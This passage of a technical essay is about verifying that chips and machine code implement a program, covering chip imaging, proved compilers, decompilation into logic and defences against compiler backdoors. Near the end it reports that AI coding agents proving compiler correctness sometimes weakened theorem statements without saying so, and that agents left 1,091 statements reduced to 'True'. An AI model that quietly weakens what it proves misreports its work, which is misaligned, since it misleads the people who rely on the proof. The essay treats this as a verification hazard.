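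The same method can compare the recovered circuit with the original design. A verifier who has no design can instead use the recovered netlist as the bottom layer of a proof and show directly that it implements the instruction set. Simulating the netlist first is sensible. If the summing program runs on it and A and B hold 2 and 3 at the second test, the netlist is probably free of the most obvious extraction errors.

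When the recovered circuit doesn't match the design, either the chip is different or the software misread an image, and someone has to recheck the image or open another chip to find out which. An error can also hide a difference, for example when software that assigns each cell to the most similar picture in its library labels a slightly altered cell as the original.

According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all published methods for analyzing netlists assume that the netlist contains no errors, which is unrealistic for one extracted from photographs. No system yet performs the whole analysis automatically. Karadağ and colleagues also tried to repeat published results and succeeded for only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because tools and data were missing, so claims of near-perfect accuracy warrant caution.

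### Reading the stored bits

The netlist shows what the processor does with instructions, but the verifier also needs to know which instructions are in memory.

The easiest memory to read is mask ROM, whose contents the factory sets permanently with one of the masks that shape the chip's layers. Goodspeed's *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* describes software that reads the bits from photographs, and a second tool that puts them in their logical order, because neighboring bits on the chip may belong to different bytes.

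What a byte means depends on the order in which its bits are read and on which physical state is taken as 1. The summing program's second byte, 00100101, means "if A holds 0, go to address 5". Read from right to left, it is 10100100, which begins with the code for OUT B. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the original byte gives 11011010, which begins with the code for HALT.

If the verifier has the netlist, the wiring between memory and processor determines the correct reading. Without it, the verifier can try different readings until the bytes make sense. This resembles the trick that made a rock compute a sum, but here the number of readings is limited. Seven rows of eight bits allow 7! orders of the rows, 8! orders of the columns and two ways to assign 0 and 1, or about 406 million readings. The 56 bits have 2⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance that random bits would produce the seven expected bytes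 under any of these readings is less than one in 100 million.

Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power but can be rewritten, stores bits as electrical charge. A 0 and a 1 have the same shape, so an ordinary photograph doesn't distinguish them. In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016) prepared a chip from the back to expose the thin insulating layer next to the stored charge. An electron microscope in a suitable mode then showed the two bit values differently. Their chip had features of 0.35 micrometers, which is very large by current standards.

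Working memory and registers are harder to read. Static RAM stores bits the way a flip-flop does and keeps them only while it has power. Stripping a chip's metal layers removes the wires that supply the power, so the bits are lost before anyone can photograph the transistors. *Lecture 10*, from a course on hardware reverse engineering, notes that reading a static RAM with a backup battery may require opening the package without interrupting the power.

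These contents also change as the machine runs. Registers A and B take new values on every pass of the loop, so to check the second row of the trace, a verifier has to stop the clock at the right moment and read them. The machine could report its own memory, but the verifier would then have to trust the circuits and software that produce the report. Huang suggests that verifiers could in the future heat one spot on a running chip with a laser and read the data there from the change in power consumption.

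The verifier often doesn't need to read volatile memory. If the seven bytes are in mask ROM and the circuit sets the program counter to 0 at power-on, these facts and the netlist determine what the machine does with any input. If a machine copies its program from a disk at startup, the verifier has to check the disk and the code that copies it.

In an FPGA, such as the one that ran the Silver processor, stored bits determine the circuit itself, so photographs of the silicon would show the same general-purpose fabric whether or not it was configured as Silver. The configuration is usually in static RAM, so another memory chip has to supply it each time the power comes on, and a verifier can copy it from there. The verifier must also know which bit controls which gate or connection, which manufacturers rarely publish. Researchers work this out by generating configuration files for designs that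 differ in one element and comparing the files. Karadağ and colleagues point out that some papers claim to recover everything but test the claim only on tiny circuits, in one case a three-bit adder.

### The Visual 6502

The best-known recovery of a complete processor, the MOS 6502, began as historical preservation. The 6502 powered several early home computers, including the Apple I. Its original paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, so in 2009 Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman set out to recover the circuit from surviving chips.

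The MOS 6502D chip measures only 4 by 3.5 millimeters, but its features are large enough to see with a light microscope. *Photos of MOS 6502D* describes how a team photographed the surface, stripped off the metal and the layer below it, photographed the exposed silicon and aligned the two pictures. The team traced the shapes in each layer as polygons, and a program turned the polygons into a list of transistors and wires that a simulator could run.

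*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that the reconstruction used 72 photographic tiles, totaling 342 million pixels, which yielded 3,510 transistors. The chip also contains 1,018 transistors of another kind, which pull wires up to the supply voltage. The team couldn't photograph the layer that identifies these, so they inferred them from the rest of the circuit. This inference assumes that the designers followed normal practice, which is reasonable for a historical chip, but a verifier looking for deliberate changes can't rely on it.

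In *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, James and colleagues report that the model was correct as soon as they finished tracing the layers. Without the original design, the main evidence for this is that the simulated chip works well enough to run video games. This evidence is stronger the more errors there are that would stop a game from running, and Jonas and Kording's experiments give some idea of how many would.

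### A processor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would explain a system that people already understand. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated processor and recorded the state of every transistor. A good method should have led them toward the account in an engineering textbook, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and changes some registers.

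In one experiment, researchers forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Neuroscientists similarly study which abilities an animal loses after damage to part of its brain.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

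The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. The 186 transistors in the third row are parts of general circuits such as adders, and would probably matter to different games in different ways, so they shouldn't be mistaken for transistors specific to Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

The last row shows that about 45 percent of the transistors can be stuck on without preventing any of the games from starting. A verifier who accepts a chip, or a reconstruction of one, because familiar software starts on it could therefore miss many faults.

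The other methods also found patterns without explaining how the processor works, such as how it adds two numbers. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness. The average activity of different regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, some of which matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

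*Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, an earlier study, used an algorithm to sort the transistors around the 6502's registers into types by position and connections. Some types matched real roles, such as storing a bit or acting as an inverter. But the transistors were all physically of one type, and the groups didn't show how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording discuss several reasons why methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain: brains are analog and highly parallel, they evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They reply that the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small, deterministic and completely open to experiment. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that each method would fail on a brain for the same reasons.

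The experiments were also rather crude. The games used many parts of the processor at once, and the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them. If the processor had only been adding numbers, damage to the adder would have been much easier to recognize. Jonas and Kording agree that controlling the exact code it ran would have helped.

They also say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. A verifier usually knows this and starts with an instruction set and a specific program. The failure of methods that look for structure without a hypothesis is therefore less discouraging for verification than for neuroscience. It is more worrying for anyone who has to discover an unknown program or the algorithm inside a trained neural network.

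### Searching for altered chips

Companies that design chips often send the plans to an outside factory, which could change them before production. Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether microscope images would reveal such changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) summarizes the study.

A research team had four chips, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, and the design files for all of them. Since the team couldn't alter the finished chips, one member made small changes to the design files. The others compared the files with several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers, without knowing what the changes were or where they had been made.

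The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They found every change in the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometer chips but missed three in the 28-nanometer chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. Out of more than 1.5 million cells, the software also flagged 500 that nobody had changed. These false alarms affected only about one cell in 3,000 but made up 93 percent of the 537 alarms, so a person has to examine every alarm before calling a chip altered. Because the comparison went cell by cell, it probably wouldn't reveal a change confined to the wiring above the cells.

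Newer chips are even harder to read. Karadağ and colleagues searched for papers up to December 2025 and found that most published work on reading chips covers the 180 to 28 nanometer generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover the type of transistor that followed, and none cover the type that entered production around 2022. Government and commercial laboratories may be further ahead, since they do much of the practical work and publish little of it.

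### Destroying some chips to check the rest

Even a perfect inspection by electron microscope destroys the chip, so a buyer can only inspect some chips this way and draw conclusions about the others.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 chips are altered, and the buyer destroys 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60.

So the inspection misses all ten about 60 percent of the time, even if it never overlooks an altered chip that is in the sample. If it overlooks 3 in 40, as in the Bochum study, the figure rises to about 62 percent. Even with perfect inspection, the buyer would have to destroy 258 chips to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip.

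If one chip in 1,000 is altered, destructively inspecting 50 chosen at random will miss it 95 percent of the time. This is a serious problem if an attacker needs only one altered chip in the right place. Sampling works much better against changes to the factory's masks, which affect every chip made from them. One careful inspection can then be enough, provided that all the chips came from the same masks.

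The sample also has to be random. If the supplier chooses which chips to send for inspection, inspectors may learn very little about the rest from a clean result.

### Looking inside without destroying the chip

X-ray ptychography can image a chip's transistors without removing any layers. A computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the patterns that X-rays form after passing through the chip. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, the resolution was until recently about 15 nanometers, too coarse for the smallest modern transistors. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that researchers using the Swiss Light Source achieved 4 nanometers in 2024, beating their own 2017 record.

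The image took 40 hours of data collection. Improvements to the X-ray beam could in theory reduce this to one hour. However, Courbon noted in an earlier paper that X-ray methods had covered only a few cubic micrometers of a chip. If the circuitry of a chip the size of the 6502 were 10 micrometers deep, it would occupy 140 million cubic micrometers. The X-ray source is the size of a building and few exist, so the owner has to send the chip there and back. Huang points out that somebody could tamper with it or replace it on the way.

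Huang's infrared method is far less precise, but it works on a chip that is already in a finished product. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers, and ordinary digital cameras can detect some of this light once their infrared filter is removed. He shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. The package must leave the back of the chip exposed, as many packages in mobile devices do.

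In one of Huang's images, each pixel covers about 1.7 micrometers, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometer chip is about 0.8 micrometers tall. The image can't show individual gates, but it does show the number and rough size of the chip's memory blocks. Huang proposes combining this kind of imaging with a self-test built into the chip. An altered chip might contain extra circuitry that fakes the right answers, so the test should be complicated enough that this circuitry would be large enough to see. He estimates that this is feasible for 28-nanometer chips, but he has not tried it on an altered one.

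The method is cheap and doesn't damage the chips, so a buyer could use it on all 1,000 instead of 50. However, it would find only fairly large changes. Some alterations affect how transistors behave without changing anything visible in the images, so infrared, X-ray and electron-microscope inspection all miss them. Huang hopes that suitable self-tests would force an attacker to add enough circuitry to make even these alterations detectable.

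## Checking machine code against source code when the compiler is known

Suppose a verifier has read the seven bytes out of the summing chip's memory and knows which compiler is supposed to have produced them. The verifier can rely on a proof that this compiler always translates correctly, check that this one translation is correct, or run the compiler again and see whether it produces the same bytes.

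The choice depends mostly on what might have gone wrong. A proved compiler suits someone who has many programs to translate and can still choose the compiler. Checking a single translation makes more sense when the machine code already exists, or when the program needs the faster code that an ordinary compiler produces. Rebuilding takes by far the least work and can reveal tampering between the compiler and the chip, but it assumes the compiler is correct.

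### A compiler proved correct once

The best-known proved compiler for C is Xavier Leroy's CompCert. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, restate its main theorem while moving the compiler from one proof assistant to another. For every source program p and every assembly program a,

if compile(p) = OK(a), then every observable behavior of a matches a behavior of p.

A verifier needs this direction because a program must allow everything its machine does. The compiler works in a series of passes, each with its own simulation proof, and these proofs combine into one, as they do for CakeML.

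Under the theorem, the machine code may do anything once a run of p reaches undefined behavior, such as a read past the end of an array. The theorem still covers signed integer overflow, because CompCert's definition of C makes the result wrap, although the C standard leaves it undefined. The theorem applies only when the program compiles without an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

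CompCert's proof covers the translation from a syntax tree, the structured form of a program after the compiler has read its text, to a similar structure for assembly code. It doesn't cover the preprocessor and parser, which run before this translation, or the assembler and linker, which run after it. If the parser misread s + n as s − n, the rest of CompCert would correctly translate the wrong program. If the assembler encoded "JZ A, 5" with a 4 in place of the 5, the result would be the machine that loops forever, even though the assembly code was right.

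A user also has to trust the definitions of C and assembly language, the proof checker, and the tools that turn the compiler's definition into an executable program.

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs. It also produces slower machine code than an ordinary compiler does. Wang and colleagues found that code from GCC ran in about 20 percent less time than code from CompCert on 29 test programs. This is probably one reason most C programmers still use GCC or Clang.

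### What random testing finds

Tests can reveal compiler errors in the parts a proof leaves out. A common method is to generate a random program, compile it with several compilers, and run the compiled versions. If their outputs differ and the program has no undefined behavior, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith, which Yang and colleagues published in 2011, generates C programs for this purpose. It exposed wrong translations in every ordinary compiler tested, while the errors it exposed in CompCert were in parts outside the proof.

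Wang and colleagues used the method to compare their version of CompCert with the original and found 37 differences in program output. Two came from undefined behavior, and the other 35 came from programs that mixed code from two compilers. CompCert and GCC pass certain data structures between functions in different ways, so a function compiled by one could misread data from a function compiled by the other. When the same compiler translated both functions, the outputs matched. A verifier whose program combines machine code from several compilers therefore needs to check separately how each compiler passes these structures.

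Tests can also check the processor model that a compiler proof relies on. Rinard (2026) did this for Axon, a verified compiler for a small language, in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. His test program generates random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, computes their effect from the model, runs them on a real processor from the same starting state, and compares the final states. If the states differ, either the model is wrong or the compiler prints its assembly code incorrectly. In either case, the compiler's theorem may not hold on the real machine.

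A proof can miss a bug even when its model describes the processor correctly. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, reports that the Axon compiler generated code that stored values in register x18. The processor treats x18 as an ordinary register, but macOS reserves it, so a program can't rely on a value stored there to remain unchanged. The model covered the hardware but not the operating system's rules. A test exposed the bug because the compiled program's output differed from that of a reference version.

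### Checking one translation

Translation validation checks the output of one compiler run without proving anything about the compiler in general. CompCert does this for register allocation, the step that decides which values to keep in registers. An unverified routine produces an allocation, and a checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects it.

Axon treats all its optimizations this way. Each optimization must produce a certificate along with the new code. For every step of the new code, the certificate gives a path of instructions through the old code and lists which values must be equal at both ends. For example, when GCC rewrites the loop to add two numbers per pass, a certificate could match one pass of the new loop with two passes of the old one. If the certificate fails its check, Axon discards the optimization and keeps the old code.

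An optimizer can be unreliable without doing harm if its output has to pass such a check. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites code and has to try again whenever Alive2, an automatic equivalence checker for LLVM code, doesn't accept the result.

GCC doesn't supply certificates, so a verifier has to start from the machine code. *Formal verification of machine-code programs* (Myreen, 2008) introduces a method for this called decompilation into logic. Unlike an ordinary decompiler, which produces source code that may be wrong, this method produces a mathematical function and a theorem that the machine code computes it.

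#### Five ARM instructions

Myreen's example counts the elements of a linked list, a structure in which each element stores the address of the next and the last one stores 0. Register r1 holds the address of the first element, and r0 will hold the count.

| Address | Stored word (hexadecimal) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| p | E3A00000 | r0 becomes 0 |
| p + 4 | E3510000 | set flag Z if r1 is 0, otherwise clear it |
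| p + 8 | 12800001 | if Z is clear, add 1 to r0 |
| p + 12 | 15911000 | if Z is clear, load r1 from the memory address in r1 |
| p + 16 | 1AFFFFFB | if Z is clear, go to p + 4 |

The decompiler first uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to prove a small theorem describing each instruction's effect. An instruction that depends on a flag gets two theorems. For the instruction at p + 8, one theorem covers the case where r0 increases by 1, and the other covers the case where execution only moves on to the next instruction.

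The decompiler then works out the order of execution from these theorems. Control can go from p + 16 back to p + 4, so the last four instructions form a loop. It chains the small theorems to prove one theorem about a single pass through the loop. If r1 is 0, the loop ends and nothing changes. Otherwise r0 goes up by 1, r1 takes the value stored at the address it held, and control returns to p + 4.

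A general rule about loops turns this theorem into a function g that calls itself once per pass. The decompiler then treats the whole loop as a single instruction and adds the instruction at the top to get the function f. Here m(r1) is the content of memory at address r1.

```
f(r0, r1, m) = g(0, r1, m)

g(r0, r1, m) = if r1 = 0 then (r0, r1, m)
               else g(r0 + 1, m(r1), m)
```

The decompiler also collects the conditions under which this holds. Every address that the code reads must be aligned and lie in the described part of memory, and the loop must end. The final theorem states that if these conditions hold and the five words start running at p, execution reaches p + 20 with the registers and memory that f gives. The theorem does not cover a list that loops back on itself, because the conditions fail.

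All of this is automatic. A person then has to prove that f counts the elements of a list. Myreen's proof took 15 lines and required no further reasoning about ARM. He also decompiled versions of the program for x86 and PowerPC processors. Their instructions differ, but a three-line proof showed that the extracted functions are equal, so the result about lists applied to all three versions.

The decompiler doesn't need to be trusted, though the model of the processor has to be right. The decompiler guesses where the loops are, but the proof assistant checks every step, so a bad guess leads to a failure rather than a false theorem.

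Applied to the seven bytes in the summing chip, the same procedure would start with B at 0 and give

```
sum(A, B) = if A = 0 then B
            else sum(A − 1, (B + A) mod 256)
```

This is close enough to the source program with wrapping integers to make the rest of the proof easy. If the integers had no upper limit, the proof would fail at "mod 256".

#### From five instructions to a kernel

Myreen's first decompiler could not handle some kinds of control flow, such as a call to an address stored in memory. *Decompilation into Logic*, by Myreen, Gordon and Slind, presents a version that can handle such calls. The function it extracts describes what happens before the call and, if execution returns, after it, but assumes nothing about the code that runs in between. The new version is also much faster. For a hash function of 1,352 instructions, the time to assemble the result fell from about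 an hour and a half to 56 seconds, not counting about eight minutes to evaluate the processor model.

Myreen and colleagues report decompiling the 12,000 lines of ARM code in the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein used decompilation to extend an existing machine-checked proof about seL4's C source to its machine code. They converted the C functions into the same form as the decompiled ones and used automatic solvers to compare them in pairs. The result does not depend on the compiler being correct, because the solvers compare the compiler's output with the meaning of the C code.

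### The summing loop without a loop

These methods are harder to apply when the compiler replaces a summing loop with a formula, as Clang does. Suppose a compiler replaces the loop in the summing program with n(n + 1)/2, the target machine has instructions for multiplying and halving, and integers wrap at 256.

If the machine keeps only eight bits of the product n(n + 1) before halving it, the results are as follows.

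| n | n(n + 1) | Low eight bits | Half of that | Result of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 16 | 272 | 16 | 8 | 136 |
| 22 | 506 | 250 | 125 | 253 |
| 23 | 552 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 255 | 65,280 | 0 | 0 | 128 |

The formula first disagrees with the loop at n = 16. The product is twice the sum, so keeping its low eight bits and halving them leaves only the low seven bits of the sum. The result is therefore wrong whenever the top bit of the right answer is 1.

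This happens for exactly 128 of the 256 inputs, because the loop produces each value from 0 to 255 once. If two inputs a > b gave the same result, (a − b)(a + b + 1) would be a multiple of 512. One of the two factors is odd, so the other would have to be a multiple of 512, but both are smaller than that.

A chip with the correct seven bytes and the top bit of its adder stuck at 0 would give the same wrong outputs if DEC A does not use that adder. So a verifier could not determine from the outputs alone whether the compiler or the factory introduced the error.

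Keeping more bits of the product solves the problem. Nine bits are enough, since halving them leaves all eight bits of the sum, and 16 bits hold the whole product for every input. A compiler limited to eight bits might instead halve whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying. That works for every input except 255, where n + 1 wraps to 0 and the machine outputs 0 instead of 128. A test of 100 different inputs chosen at random would miss this error about 61 percent of the time.

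#### Proving the replacement

Some validators would miss the original error too. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times. A validator that followed the loop for at most 15 passes would compare the two programs only on inputs 0 to 15, where they agree, so it would find no error in the faulty formula.

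With a certificate in Axon's style, by contrast, the checker would probably have to reject even the correct formula. The certificate matches each step of the new code with one definite path through the old code, but the formula replaces a loop whose number of passes depends on n. If the checker rejected the formula, Axon would keep the loop, so the output would still be right.

The earlier proof about the summing circuit covers every input because it shows that s + n(n + 1)/2 has the same remainder when divided by 256 throughout the loop. A checker that only follows the two programs side by side will not find this relationship, so somebody has to find it.

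Ye and colleagues describe how to use a fast replacement that is correct only under some condition. The new program tests the condition and runs the old code if it doesn't hold. Here, the program could use the faulty eight-bit formula when n is below 16 and run the loop otherwise, which provably gives the loop's result for every input.

#### Whether it is still the same program

Whether the corrected formula implements the loop program depends on what the claim counts as observable.

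| What the claim counts | Does the formula implement the loop program? |
|---|---|
| The output byte | Yes, for all 256 inputs |
| The output byte, before a deadline | Yes, if the formula is fast enough |
| The exact time of the output | No. The loop's time grows with n, and the formula's need not |
| The value of s after each pass | No. The intermediate sums never exist |

CompCert's theorem concerns observable behavior in the first sense. It would allow the replacement, but it would also allow a compiler to make a program slower or make its running time reveal more about its inputs. Timing matters to a programmer who wrote the loop to create a delay, or who doesn't want an observer to work out n from the running time. Computing the formula doesn't have to take longer for larger n, as the loop does, so the optimized code may be safer against such an observer.

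If the programmer moved "output s" inside the loop, the intermediate sums would become observable, and a correct compiler could no longer drop them. Ye and colleagues warn that if too little counts as observable, a rewrite can drop behavior that other parts of the software rely on.

### Rebuilding and comparing bit for bit

The simplest check is to compile the source again and compare the result with the bytes in the chip. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, toolchain and settings always give the same bits. Many builds are not reproducible at first, because the compiler may write the date into its output, include the name of the folder it ran in, or process files in whatever order the operating system lists them. Developers have to remove or fix each of these before the comparison is useful.

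If the bits are equal, the chip holds what this toolchain produces from this source. Nobody changed the bytes between the build and the chip, unless the person rebuilding used the same altered tools, which is a good reason to have several people rebuild independently on different machines. Equality does not show that the translation is correct. If the compiler uses the eight-bit formula, everyone who rebuilds the program will get the same wrong bytes. But if the compiler has a proof like CompCert's, equality lets a verifier apply the theorem to the bytes in memory.

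A difference doesn't show that anything is wrong, either. In the summing program, five of the seven instructions don't need an address, so each has five unused bits. If the processor ignores those bits, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) different sequences of seven bytes do exactly the same thing. A rebuild with another assembler could produce any of them. The verifier would then have to go back to comparing what the bytes do.

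#### A compiler that adds something

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that ordinary rebuilding can't detect. A compiler is a program, and people usually compile its source with an earlier copy of the same compiler. Suppose an attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiled copy adds a secret way in whenever it compiles a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. The altered copy also recognizes the compiler's own source and adds both changes to any new compiler it builds. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source. After that, the attack doesn't appear in any source code, but every new compiler built with the altered copy still contains both changes.

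Reading the source reveals nothing, and neither does rebuilding, since everyone who rebuilds with a copy of this compiler gets the same altered bits.

#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler T to check a suspect compiler C against its source code S.

1. Compile S with T. The result is a compiler X.
2. Compile S with X. The result is a compiler Y.
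3. Compare Y with C, bit for bit.

X will almost certainly differ from C, because T generates code in its own way. But if T translated S correctly, X behaves as S prescribes, so Y is what a faithful copy of the compiler produces from its own source. C is supposed to have been produced the same way, so Y and C should be identical. If C contains Thompson's alteration, they will differ, because no altered copy of C was used to make Y.

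The argument relies on several assumptions. T must translate S correctly, but it can be slow and may mistranslate other programs. The output of S must depend only on its input and settings, and S must not rely on anything that its language leaves undefined. The verifier needs the exact source and settings that produced C. If a different compiler built C, the verifier must use that compiler's source in step 1. The computer must run the steps correctly, and the comparison program must correctly report whether the bits match.

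If Y and C match, C contains exactly what its source prescribes. An attacker could still defeat the test by altering T to insert the same trick when it compiles S, but repeating the test with several unrelated compilers makes that harder. The test doesn't show that S is a good compiler, because if S contains the faulty summing formula or an openly written back door, C and Y will both have it and will match. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a date in the output.

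One way to get the second compiler is to start from a program so small that a person can check every byte against the processor's manual, as we did with the seven bytes of the summing program. A few hundred bytes are enough for a tool that converts typed digits into machine code. That tool can build a simple assembler, which can build a primitive compiler, and so on up to a full C compiler. People can read the source of every stage, and nobody has to accept a large compiled program on trust. This check does not cover the processor or whatever software starts it.

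### Correctness proofs written by machines

The main argument against proving compilers or single translations correct used to be the labor, but that changed considerably in 2026. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The agent took about 96 hours, with Paraskevopoulou guiding it and an existing proof of a closely related pass as a model. Human experts had needed several months for that earlier proof.

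The theorem covers only programs that finish. The older proof handled programs that run forever by counting steps, which required the translated program to take at least as many steps as the original. The new pass sometimes saves a step, so that argument fails. The agent found a counterexample, but at one point it also removed the requirement from the statement it was proving, without saying so. The proof assistant accepted the weaker statement, and the change was discovered only when the top-level theorem had to be proved.

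Rinard saw similar behavior with Axon, a compiler whose code and proofs Claude Code also wrote. The agent finished it in 34 days, and Rinard did not read the proofs. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the conclusion, added an assumption or left a gap with an explanation of why that was acceptable.

This problem was much larger when CompCert was moved to the proof assistant Lean. One person directed many agents working in parallel for about six weeks. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. When other agents compared the translation with the original, they found 1,091 statements that now read just "True", which is trivial to prove. The project had seemed to build without errors, but only because the main build didn't include the translated files.

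Most of those statements are internal to the chain of proofs, so a person who wants to rely on the result can concentrate on the definitions of C and assembly language and on the final theorem, including how it defines a match between a C program and its assembly code. Wang and colleagues have no proof that the definitions and theorem mean the same in Lean as in the original. They rely on audits and on tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs.

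Cheap proofs also make it more practical to verify each executable separately. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) does this for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. No compiler that has been proved correct covers the whole path to Ethereum's machine code. Most contracts are written in Solidity, whose optimizing compiler has a record of wrong translations. The meaning of the source text also depends on the compiler's version. Before version 0.8, an addition that overflowed wrapped around silently. Since then, an overflow has made the program stop and undo its changes. The same source text for the summing program could therefore be right under one version and wrong under the next.

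They avoid this by writing a specification in their own language, in which integers have no upper limit and any wrapping has to be explicit. An agent then proves that everything the contract's machine code does matches the specification, except when a run exhausts its computation budget. Agents completed such proofs for 35 real contracts. The nine proofs that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured in detail took between six and 35 hours each. After one change to a contract's source, repairing the proof took less than two hours, compared with 18 for the original.

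The proofs link the machine code to the specification, not to the Solidity source. A program drafts the specification from the source, an agent completes it, and tests compare it with the machine code before the proof begins. An error in the specification can make the proof fail, but it can't make a false claim about the machine code provable. People still have to read the specification to check whether it describes the contract they wanted. The proofs use no knowledge of the compiler, so the method also works for handwritten machine code.

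## Finding the program when the compiler or the language is unknown

Suppose the verifier has the seven bytes and the five lines of source but doesn't know which compiler produced the bytes. This hardly matters if the verifier knows the rules of the source language. The proof that the bytes implement the summing program relied on the effects of the seven instructions and the meaning of the source, not on the compiler. Decompilation into logic doesn't depend on the compiler either. Knowing the compiler makes a proof easier to find, because it suggests which register holds which variable and how the compiler may have changed a loop, but a proof found by guessing is just as valid.

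An unknown language is a much bigger problem than an unknown compiler. The verifier may have source text without the rules that give it meaning, or no source text at all. The verifier can still use the bits to recover some program that behaves as the machine does, in any language the verifier chooses. But the bits don't determine the original program or the language it was written in.

### A compiler can turn anything into anything

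It is tempting to state the claim as "some compiler translates this source into these bytes". Unfortunately, this is true of every source and every string of bytes. Here is a compiler that translates a chess program into the seven bytes of the summing program:

```
if the source is exactly this chess program:
    output the seven bytes
otherwise:
    run an ordinary compiler
```

The trick is the one that made a rock add numbers, with the compiler in place of the state map.

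The claim that some compiler translates source S into bytes B gains some content if we require the compiler to preserve the meaning of every source it accepts, but it is then equivalent to the claim that B implements S. If a meaning-preserving compiler translates S into B, then B implements S by definition. Conversely, if B implements S, we can write a compiler that outputs B when it receives S and rejects everything else, and this compiler preserves meaning. The verifier may as well prove directly that B implements S.

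A claim about one particular compiler is a claim about history, for example that version 12 of GCC, with certain settings, produced these bytes from this source. Rebuilding the program can provide evidence for such a claim. That evidence is needed to check whether a manufacturer used the source code it published, but not to check whether the chip computes the right results.

### Source text without a language

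Suppose the verifier finds the five lines of source next to the chip but doesn't recognize the language. The chip outputs 20 for input 23, so the verifier concludes that the language's integers wrap at 256. This may well be right, but the output is then no longer evidence that the translation is correct, because a faulty translation from a language with unlimited integers could have produced the same 20.

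Other programs can resolve this circularity. With 50 more pairs of source text and machine code in the same language, the verifier could work out the rules from 40 and test them on the other 10. If additions wrap in every pair, either wrapping is a rule of the language or the compiler makes the same mistake every time. If people only ever used the language through that compiler, it's not clear that a consistent mistake would differ from a rule.

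Without source text, the verifier has even more freedom. The seven bytes could have come from a while loop, a function that calls itself, assembly language, or a language whose only construct is "add the numbers up to n". Each of these correctly describes what the bytes do, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as old notes or a backup disk.

Often nobody needs the original source code. *Using a Decompiler for Real-World Source Recovery* (Van Emmerik and Waddington, 2004) describes investors who had bought the rights to a speech-analysis program. They had source code for a prototype, but only an executable for the final version, which gave more reliable results. They wanted source code that would give the same results as the executable, and didn't need it to match the lost source line by line. The project recovered the core algorithm.

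### What no general method can do

No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Given any program P, let Q be a program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs 1, and let R be a program that only outputs 1. Q and R behave the same if and only if P finishes. A method that could always decide whether two programs behave the same could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, such as the one for the seL4 kernel.

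Strictly speaking, the argument applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so if it runs in isolation for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one and will loop forever. So in principle, we can settle every question about equivalence by following each run until it ends or repeats a state.

The summing chip is easy to check exhaustively, since running all 256 inputs takes 131,328 instructions in total, up to and including each output. But a machine with 64 KiB of memory, a common size for home computers in the early 1980s, stores 524,288 bits and so has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible memory states, a number with 157,827 digits. A verifier has to find an argument that covers a great many states at once, and knowing that memory is finite does not help find one.

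#### Separating code from data

Even listing a program's instructions can be impossible in general. The processor executes the bytes after a loop only if the loop ends, so telling instructions from data is as hard as deciding whether programs finish.

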